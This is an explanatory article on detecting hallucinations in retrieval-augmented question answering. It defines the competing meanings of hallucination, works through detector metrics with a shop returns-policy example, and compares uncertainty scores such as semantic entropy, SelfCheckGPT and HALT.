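# Detecting hallucinations in retrieval-augmented question answering with uncertainty scores and model self-evaluation

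## What counts as a hallucination when a model answers from documents, and how is a detector scored?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages relevant to a question from a collection of documents, and a language model receives them with the question before it writes its answer. Organisations use RAG when the answer lies in material that the model did not learn in training, such as company policies, case files or recent reports. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered about 56% of 1,000 short factual questions wrongly when it had no documents. Three commercial RAG systems, working from a collection with one web page per question, answered only 2 to 3% of them wrongly.

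Some RAG answers are still false, and some have no basis in the documents. Researchers call these hallucinations, though they disagree about which answers the word covers. A hallucination detector is a program that flags suspect answers as the system produces them, without a correct answer to compare them with.

### How a RAG system writes an answer

A shop's returns policy allows customers 30 days to return unopened goods and 14 days to return opened goods. A customer asks the shop's chatbot how long they have to return opened headphones.

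Before any question arrives, the system cuts the shop's documents into short chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It converts the customer's question the same way and picks the chunks with the nearest vectors. Another model, the reranker, often reorders these chunks and keeps the best few. The selected chunks go into the answering model's prompt, where they form the context. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a pipeline of this kind to reflect common practice in industry.

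The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In the notation of Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, $x$ is the question, $r$ is the set of retrieved passages and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. At step $t$ the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws the next token from that distribution:

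$$y_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r)$$

Under greedy decoding, the system takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. After "You have", the model might give "14" a probability of 0.7 and "30" a probability of 0.25. These probabilities depend on both the retrieved passages and the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without any context. The formula does not separate the two influences. The procedure is the same when $r$ holds nothing useful. There is always a most probable next token, so the chatbot can write the customer a fluent reply even if the returns policy is missing from the prompt.

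### Where the answer goes wrong

The model may not receive the passage it needs to answer a question. Leung and colleagues sorted RAG errors into 16 types by the stage that caused them, and several types involve this problem. In one of their cases, a user asked which platform the firm Sunrise Holidays had introduced in April 2019, but the retrieved chunk began just after the sentence that named it. In another, the question concerned two companies, but every top-ranked chunk dealt with only one of them. Rerankers can also exclude the right chunk by placing it below the cut-off.

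A system should decline to answer when its documents lack the answer, but systems differ widely in how often they do. Do Rosario and colleagues found that their document collection lacked the answer to 18 of the 1,000 questions. They kept these as "canaries" and put each one to every system three times, giving each system 54 chances to decline. Google's system, running Gemini 3 Flash, answered 98.1% of the time. OpenAI's, running GPT-5.4, answered 22.2% of the time, and CustomGPT.ai's, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16.7%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a small set, but the gap between Google's system and the other two is much too wide to be due to chance. All three systems were right 97 to 98% of the time when they answered, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this gap.

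An answer that the retrieved passages don't support may still be correct. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer to the question. When the context was insufficient, the larger models they tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) often answered incorrectly instead of abstaining. Yet leading models also answered correctly in 35 to 62% of such cases, sometimes from parametric knowledge and sometimes by building on a partial clue in the passages.

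A passage can also be false. Suppose the shop cut the period for opened goods to 7 days last month but left the old page in its collection. A model that reads the old page correctly will give the customer the wrong figure, and comparing the answer with the page will not reveal the mistake because the page has the same mistake. Fadeeva and colleagues recreated this situation by having GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors in dates, people, places and events.

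A model can also misread a passage that is present and true. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of RAG answers with human annotations, includes an example about ultrasound scans in pregnancy. In the passage, the recommended time for 3D scans is weeks 20 to 32, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model answered that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32. Leung and colleagues describe a similar error about a court judgment. The system gave one defendant's sentence correctly, but for the other it reported a right of appeal instead of the five-year sentence in the judgment.

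Misreading causes about as many errors as failed search, at least in the one count available. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) traces the sources of 200 errors made by its RAG system, which refines its searches over several rounds. Retrieval accounted for 32.5% of the errors, and another 31.0% arose in generation, after the right evidence had reached the model. The balance depends on the questions, and on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that often ask about obscure facts, retrieval accounted for 47% of the errors. A better search engine would therefore still leave many errors for the detector to catch.

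### Faithful, factual and correct

Detectors often work on claims, which are single statements that can be extracted from an answer and assessed separately. Fadeeva and colleagues call a claim faithful if the retrieved passages entail it, and factual if it is true. A claim can have one property without the other, as in the returns policy example.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
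| **The policy page supports it** | "You have 14 days to return opened goods." | The same sentence, after the shop has cut the period to 7 days and the retriever has found the old page |
| **The policy page does not support it** | "Refunds go to the card you paid with." The shop does this, but the page does not mention it | "You have 60 days to return opened goods." |

Correctness brings in the question. An answer is correct if it gives the customer the right reply to what the customer asked.

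Now suppose the chatbot replies "30 days". A checker that looks for matching numbers will pass this answer because the figure appears on the policy page. A more careful checker can also go wrong if it receives only those two words, because they don't specify what the 30 days are for. The answer is faithful and factual if it refers to unopened goods. As a reply to this customer, however, it means that opened goods can be returned within 30 days, which the page contradicts. Fadeeva and colleagues address this by joining the question to a short answer before comparing it with the passages.

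That repair does not cover every case. If the chatbot writes "Unopened goods can be returned within 30 days", the sentence is true and the page fully supports it, but the customer still has no answer and may well be misled. Leung and colleagues call this contextual misalignment. In their example, a user wanted the facts of a murder case, and the system gave the verdict and the life sentence but did not describe the crime. Such an answer passes tests of both faithfulness and factuality.

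### The dispute over the word

Niu and colleagues instructed the RAGTruth annotators to mark every statement that the context does not support as a hallucination, even if it may be true. Their examples are a local officer's name that the source never gives and a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. They argue that models have a relatively high chance of error when they supply detailed facts from memory, partly because that memory may be out of date, and that RAG applications usually instruct the model not to do so. They added a separate mark for statements that may be true, so that other researchers can treat them differently. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) also labels answers by whether the context supports them. By this standard, the chatbot's true remark about refunds to the customer's card is a hallucination.

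Fadeeva and colleagues, who designed a detector called FRANQ, reject that result. They count only false statements as hallucinations, reasoning that someone checking facts needs to find false statements more than unsourced ones. Under their definition, the 14-day answer from the outdated page is a hallucination, but the remark about refunds is not.

Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*, use "hallucination" as a synonym for an incorrect response because users care whether they can trust the answer. They work for Cleanlab, a company that sells detection software. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, also tests detectors by whether they catch incorrect responses. Of the three conventions, this is the only one under which a true but irrelevant reply clearly counts as a failure.

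Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue the opposite, that hallucination and factual error are separate problems and need separate benchmarks. They say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its input or its training data. In one of their examples, a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where the games were held according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but has hallucinated, because its answer contradicts the document. A model whose training ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest host is out of date but has not hallucinated. They argue that judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial, whereas hallucination can be judged against the model's input and training data. This definition suits a developer who wants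 to know whether a model is working properly, but it is much less useful to the shop's customer, because a chatbot that repeats an outdated policy does not count as hallucinating. It is also hard to apply without access to the training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in.

Papers also define "extrinsic" differently, which adds to the confusion. Chen and colleagues call a claim extrinsic when it cannot be verified from the context, while Bang and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data.

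Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fit all the definitions into one scheme. They argue that each study assumes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view of that world available to the model, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world under that policy. In their opening example, a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked for his address replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. The model has hallucinated if the reference is the passage, but not if it is the real world. The scheme is good for making a benchmark's designers state their assumptions, but it leaves the choice of assumptions to them. Claims that the reference leaves open get a third truth value, "unknown", and do not count as hallucinations. Reproducing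 the RAGTruth labels would therefore require an added rule that whatever the documents omit is false.

The number of hallucinations can depend heavily on the definition. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, and 33 of those answers were factually correct. All 53 are hallucinations if the term covers every unsupported answer, but only 20 are if it covers only false ones. A detector that flagged all 53 would make no errors under the first definition and 33 under the second.

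### The detector's task

A detector takes the question, the context and the answer, and returns a risk score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be bad, though Goh and colleagues reverse the scale. The detector may compute the score from the model's token probabilities, from further answers to the same question, or from a second model's assessment. If an answer's risk score is above a chosen threshold, the system can withhold the answer, pass it to a member of staff, or run a slower, more thorough search.

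The detector scores each answer without access to the correct one. Correct answers, or human judgements of the model's answers, exist only in test sets, and researchers use them afterwards to measure how well the scores matched the errors.

For example, suppose a detector scores six answers, giving the three wrong ones 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the three right ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

### Scores at a fixed threshold

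With a threshold in place, each answer is either flagged or not. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad. Recall is the share of bad answers that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the shop flags every score of 0.5 or more, it flags the answers with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Two of those three answers are wrong, so precision is 2/3. The detector has caught two of the three wrong answers, so recall is also 2/3, and F1 is 0.67. With the threshold at 0.25, it also flags the answer with a score of 0.3. Precision rises to 3/4, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.86. F1 changed even though the detector is the same, and detectors are harder to compare by F1 because it partly reflects how well someone chose the threshold.

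### Scores for the ranking

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores a detector without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. The six answers make nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than all three right answers. The wrong answer at 0.3 scores higher than the right answers at 0.2 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.5. Eight of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that assigned scores at random would average 0.5.

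AUROC can be misleadingly high when bad answers are rare. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, is stricter in that case. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision at each bad answer, and take the average. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so PR-AUC is 0.92. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that a constant score yields a PR-AUC equal to the share of errors. The chance level therefore varies with the share of errors, and it is 0.5 in this example only because half the answers are bad.

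Suppose the shop's chatbot improves, and the example now has ten right answers for every one it had before. AUROC does not change, because the same proportion of pairs is in order (80 of 90). But to flag the wrong answer at 0.3, the detector must now also flag ten right answers at 0.5, so precision at that point falls to 3/13. PR-AUC drops to 0.74 and its chance level to 0.09. PR-AUC values from two datasets are therefore comparable only if the datasets have similar shares of bad answers.

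The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures what a user gains by withholding the most uncertain answers. Withhold the six answers one at a time, starting with the highest risk, and record the share of right answers among those that remain: 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. An oracle that knew which answers were wrong would withhold those first and get 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. Random withholding leaves the share at 0.50 on average. PRR compares the areas under these three curves:

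$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{detector}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Approximating the area by the average of the six points gives (0.753 − 0.5) / (0.808 − 0.5), or 0.82, so the detector achieves about 82% of the improvement that perfect knowledge would. A value of 0 means it does no better than random withholding. Malinin and Gales (2020) use an earlier form of the measure in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* and call estimates with a negative ratio "perverse", because right answers then look riskier than wrong ones.

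An advantage of PRR over AUROC and PR-AUC is that it accepts graded quality, such as the share of supported claims in a long answer. However, its value depends on how much of the curve is included. Agnimo and colleagues compute it over the whole curve. Fadeeva and colleagues stop once half the answers have been withheld, as does *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), on the ground that nobody would run a system that withheld more than that. In the example, stopping at half leaves the first four points and lowers PRR from 0.82 to 0.61, even though the detector is unchanged.

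### Calibration

The ranking measures ignore what the scores mean as numbers. Calibration is agreement between a stated probability of error and the observed frequency of error: among answers with a risk score of 0.3, about 30% should be wrong. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give it in terms of confidence and accuracy, and the version for risk scores is equivalent. Sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by score, take the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the average risk score and the actual share of errors, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

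$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{error share}(B_m) - \text{average risk}(B_m) \bigr|$$

With two bins that meet at 0.5, the upper bin holds 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Its average risk is 0.67 and two of its three answers are wrong, so there is no gap. The lower bin has an average risk of 0.20 and one wrong answer in three, so the gap is 0.13. The lower bin holds half the answers, so ECE is half of that gap, 0.07.

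Dividing all six scores by ten keeps every pair in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.89. But the average predicted risk falls to about 4%, although half of the answers are wrong. All six scores now fall into the lower bin, and ECE rises sharply to 0.46.

A detector can also be perfectly calibrated but no use for telling good answers from bad. If it gives each of these six answers a risk of 0.5, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note this weakness of ECE, and also that ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. It is harder to get a good Brier score with a constant risk. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), so lower is better. It is 0.16 for the original scores, 0.25 for the constant and 0.44 for the original scores divided by ten.

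A real system also shows that calibration can improve while ranking barely changes. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a RAG assistant whose confidence scores were much too high, with an ECE of 0.325. Its developers applied isotonic regression, which uses answers of known quality to fit a rule that converts raw scores into probabilities. ECE fell by half, to 0.164. They also measured ranking with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which tracks the error rate as the system discards its least confident answers. As expected, this changed little, from 0.079 to 0.076, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of the scores.

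Most research on detectors reports ranking but not calibration, which is reasonable because many signals are not probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since the confidence a model states in words is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of sampled answers comes in coarse steps. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nonetheless consider AUROC less useful for deployment, and the shop example supports their view. Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop four times what a right answer earns it, the penalty that Do Rosario and colleagues use in their scoring. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.8, so the shop should send only answers with a risk below 0.2, though it breaks even at exactly 0.2. With the original scores, it would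 send at most the answers at 0.1 and 0.2, both of which are right. Dividing the scores by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but all six answers then pass and three customers receive wrong information.

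## What can token probabilities and repeated answers reveal?

Uncertainty scores are based on the idea that a model's output differs when the model lacks the fact it needs. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many texts about the footballer puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, and whichever one it picks is likely to be false. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models lacking the fact they need tend to produce a plausible falsehood instead of declining to answer.

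A model's uncertainty can appear in the token probabilities behind a single answer or in the text of several answers to the same question. Those answers should differ if the model has no firm basis for any of them.

Scores from a single answer require the model's token probabilities, which anyone running an open model can read. Many commercial providers return the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, but some return only text. Scores from repeated answers can work with text alone, but the model has to generate more of it.

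### Scores from a single answer

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. It is easier to handle as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x, r) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, r)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the shop's chatbot answers "14 days", with a probability of 0.7 for "14" and 0.99 for "days". The sequence probability is 0.69. If it instead writes "You have 14 days to return your opened headphones" in ten tokens, with 0.7 for "14" and 0.95 for each of the others, the sequence probability is 0.44. The probability of "14" is the same in both answers, but each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1.

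Length normalisation removes this penalty by averaging the logarithms instead of adding them. Perplexity is the usual form:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, r)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that every token had a probability of 1, and higher values mean more uncertainty. The short answer has a perplexity of 1.20 and the long one 1.09. The order has reversed because the long answer's nine easy tokens offset the doubtful one in the average. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalising for length assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length, and that normalising has little theoretical justification. In their tests, it made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are a word or a short phrase.

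Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the system chose. Token entropy takes in the alternatives as well. At step $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x, r)\, \log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x, r)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the model gives "14" a probability of 0.7, "30" a probability of 0.25 and one other token the remaining 0.05, the entropy at that step is 0.75 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If each of the other nine steps splits 0.95 to 0.05 between two tokens, their entropy is 0.20 each. The mean over the long answer is then 0.25, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 0.75.

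Scoring a sentence by its worst token seems to work better than averaging over all its tokens. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, without any documents. Annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so chance-level PR-AUC is 0.73. The mean negative log-probability reached 0.83 and the maximum reached 0.88. For entropy, which the researchers could compute only from the five most probable tokens, the figures were 0.81 and 0.86.

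They also tried using probabilities from a different model, as someone might do when a provider returns only text. With LLaMA-30B as the substitute, mean negative log-probability fell to 0.75, barely above chance, while mean entropy still scored 0.81. Other substitutes did little better than chance on either measure. Models differ in style, so a phrase that is natural for one can be improbable for another.

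### Entropy over wordings and over meanings

Scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about wording. If a model's probability is split between "14 days" and "two weeks", each answer scores lower, even though both mean the same thing. Sampling several answers makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Suppose the shop's system asks the model the headphones question ten times, drawing tokens at random each time. It gets "14 days" six times, "two weeks" once and "30 days" three times.

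Predictive entropy measures the spread over whole answers:

$$\text{PE} = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x, r)\, \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so in practice researchers estimate it from $B$ samples. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, write the estimate as the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers. Without probabilities, the share of samples with each wording can take their place. In the example the shares are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the entropy is

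$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, first merges answers that mean the same thing. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that express it, and the entropy is then over meanings:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x, r)\, \log p(c \mid x, r), \qquad p(c \mid x, r) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x, r)$$

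"Two weeks" joins "14 days", so the shares become 0.7 and 0.3:

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

The difference of 0.29 came from uncertainty about wording. For scale, ten samples would score 0 if they all had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one.

Semantic entropy can be calculated from the share of sampled answers with each meaning instead of from token probabilities, so it can be used when a provider returns only text. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call this version discrete semantic entropy and report that it performed about as well as the version with probabilities.

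Papers differ in how they compute "semantic entropy", so a threshold copied from one paper may be wrong for another's code. Kuhn and colleagues average $-\log p(c)$ over the meanings with equal weight, which would give 0.78 for the shares above. Farquhar and colleagues weight each meaning by its probability, as in the calculation here. Others use base-2 logarithms, which gives 0.88.

Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. Semantic entropy is by definition a score for a question, which also limits its use. The chatbot's reply gets 0.61 whether it is "14 days" or "30 days", so the shop can use the score to identify the question as risky but not to decide which of the two replies to distrust.

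### How an entailment model merges answers, and how it errs

The merging step requires checking whether two answers mean the same thing. For this, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, as a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They joined the question to each answer, ran the classifier in both directions, and counted two answers as equivalent only if each entailed the other. They processed the answers one by one, comparing each with a single member of every existing group and starting a new group if none matched.

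This shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. That isn't always true of a classifier's matches, so the groups can depend on the order of the samples.

Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier on 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares whole groupings with a human rater's and reports lower figures. Both an NLI model and a general language model agreed with the rater on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs of answers.

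Some errors split answers that belong together. Farquhar and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 to merge answers, give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. The shop would have the same problem if some samples said "14 days" and others "14 days for opened goods, 30 for unopened".

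The opposite error is more dangerous. If the classifier merged "14 days" with "30 days", semantic entropy would fall to zero despite the disagreement.

### SelfCheckGPT and the graph scores

Manakul and colleagues' own method, SelfCheckGPT, avoids grouping. It takes the answer that the user will receive and checks each of its sentences against a set of sampled answers. In the NLI version, the score of sentence $i$ is the average probability that the samples contradict it:

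$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid y_i, s^n)$$

where $y_i$ is the sentence and $s^n$ is the $n$-th of $N$ samples. With a perfect classifier and the ten samples above, "14 days" scores 0.3 and "30 days" scores 0.7. The score belongs to the answer, unlike semantic entropy, and it suits longer replies because it can pick out a single sentence. Another version prompts a language model to say whether each sample supports the sentence, counting "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0. A much cheaper one counts how often each word of the sentence occurs in the samples and takes the rarest.

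On the GPT-3 passages, with 20 samples each, the prompted version had a PR-AUC of 0.93 and the NLI version 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the best score based on token probabilities. Even the rarest-word version scored 0.86.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, object to forcing answers into groups, because sameness of meaning comes in degrees. Asked which city had Zeus as its patron, a model might answer "Olympia" or "Greece", which are neither equivalent nor unrelated. They treat the $m$ sampled answers as points in a graph and give each pair a similarity $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, typically the entailment probability averaged over both directions. The degree of an answer, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, is its total similarity to all the samples, itself included. With $W$ as the table of similarities and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of degrees, the degree score is the average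 dissimilarity over all pairs:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = \frac{\text{trace}(mI - D)}{m^2}$$

Each answer also gets its own confidence, $d_i / m$. If similarity in the returns example is 1 between answers with the same meaning and 0 between the rest, the seven "14 days" answers each have degree 7 and the three "30 days" answers each have degree 3. The degree score is (100 − 58)/100, or 0.42, and the confidence is 0.7 for "14 days" and 0.3 for "30 days".

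The eigenvalue score estimates how many meanings there are without requiring a whole number. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's normalised Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

When answers have a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and the rest are 1. The score then equals the number of groups, which is 2 here. If the NLI model instead gave "14 days" and "30 days" a similarity of 0.2, the score would drop to 1.60.

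Lin and colleagues tested these scores with 20 samples per question on OPT-13B, LLaMA-13B, a LLaMA 2 model and GPT-3.5. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, keeping only the half of answers with the lowest degree score raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. The graph scores clearly beat semantic entropy there, but semantic entropy was slightly ahead with LLaMA 2 on the same questions. The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice between degrees and eigenvalues. Measuring similarity by the absence of contradiction worked less well than measuring it by entailment, possibly because bad answers can differ without contradicting one another. In one of their examples, the model was asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating and gave ten replies, including "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Most were useless, but few contradicted one another, so the contradiction-based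 uncertainty score was low.

### The results that made semantic entropy popular

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, counting an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer. With the largest model, AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, where the model had no documents, and 0.77 on CoQA, where it answered from a supporting paragraph. Counting distinct meanings alone gave 0.79 and 0.66. In ten samples per question, the model gave an average of 3.89 distinct meanings on TriviaQA questions it got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right. On CoQA the averages were much closer, at 1.77 and 1.27.

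Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test, with six LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting incorrect answers. Entropy calculated without merging answers that share a meaning had 0.691, and P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is true, had 0.698. They also adapted the method to biographies written by GPT-4, where semantic entropy again beat both baselines. For this test, they split each biography into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

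These figures, often quoted for hallucination detection in general, come from a test that gave the models no passages to answer from. SQuAD, one of the five datasets, normally includes passages, but Farquhar and colleagues removed them because the models made too few mistakes with them. The 0.790 therefore measures how well the method finds gaps in parametric knowledge, and most RAG errors have other causes.

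### What later tests found

Semantic entropy has scored lower in later work. Li, Dai and Li (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, testing it on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its AUROC for detecting incorrect answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 across three question sets.

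Agnimo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, which is also the closest to RAG. They tested 46 estimators on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. Every family of estimators did better than chance on short factual questions without documents, but on RAGTruth, where the models had passages, each family's average curve was close to chance.

For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the best predictor of a hallucination was the number of tokens in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. The best uncertainty estimator, which uses the model's attention weights, had an AUROC of 0.69. Longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong, and 85% of the longest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 27% of the shortest fifth. Token count was nearly useless among answers of similar length. Within each length group, sequence probability and a related estimator still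 worked for Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but sequence probability fell to chance or below for both Llama models.

The ranking of estimators on one dataset also did little to predict their ranking on another. Agnimo and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they kept the model fixed and changed the dataset, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. A developer who picks an estimator because it ranked first on trivia questions therefore has almost no reason to expect it to rank first on questions answered from documents.

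The weak results on RAGTruth may be partly due to the test's design. Its answers average 194 tokens, and one unsupported phrase makes the whole answer count as bad, so a score for the whole answer can easily obscure the signal from that phrase. The three models are also old and small. Still, the study supports sequence probability as a reasonable first method to try. It requires no extra computation, ranked near the top on average, and ordered the answers in much the same way as some of the elaborate estimators that beat it.

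### Reading the probabilities as a series

In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) criticize perplexity and mean entropy for reducing an answer to one number. Their detector instead keeps a series of measurements in token order. At each token, it records the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, and adds five derived features, such as the entropy over the alternatives and the rank of the chosen token. A small recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes this series in both directions. It then averages over only the 15% of positions where its internal response is strongest, so that a brief burst of uncertainty is not lost in a long answer. The output is a probability of hallucination.

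Unlike the other scores in this section, HALT has to be trained on labelled examples, and it used about 60,000. Shapiro and colleagues evaluated it on a collection of existing datasets that includes both reasoning and factual errors. With log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT scored 0.67 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bad and good answers. Simpler classifiers that received only summary statistics of those log-probabilities reached at most 0.43, which is good evidence that the order of the values carries information.

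HALT's gain over perplexity is smaller on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.63. Lettuce, a detector that takes the text itself as input and was trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.83.

Comparisons with sampling methods are mixed. Shapiro and colleagues set HALT's results on Llama 3.1 8B beside figures from another group's paper:

| AUROC | CoQA | SQuAD | XSUM (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
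| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

No method is best on all three, and semantic entropy performs at about chance on two of them. HALT also transfers badly between models. When the detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities was given Qwen 2.5 7B's, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. A shop that changed its chatbot's model would have to retrain the detector, which takes only minutes on one graphics processor.

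### What each score costs

The table counts work beyond generating the answer that the customer receives. The numbers of samples are those in the original tests.

| Score | Access needed | Extra answers to generate | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | 0 | None |
| Mean or maximum token entropy | Probabilities of all tokens, or of the top few | 0 | None |
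| HALT | Top 20 log-probabilities | 0 | One pass of a small network, trained for each model |
| Predictive entropy | Samples, with or without probabilities | 10 | None |
| Semantic entropy | Samples, with or without probabilities | 10 | Up to 45 comparisons, each in two directions |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | Text only | 20 | 20 NLI checks per sentence |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompted version | Text only | 20 | 20 language model calls per sentence |
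| Eigenvalue and degree scores | Text only | 20 | 190 comparisons, each in two directions |
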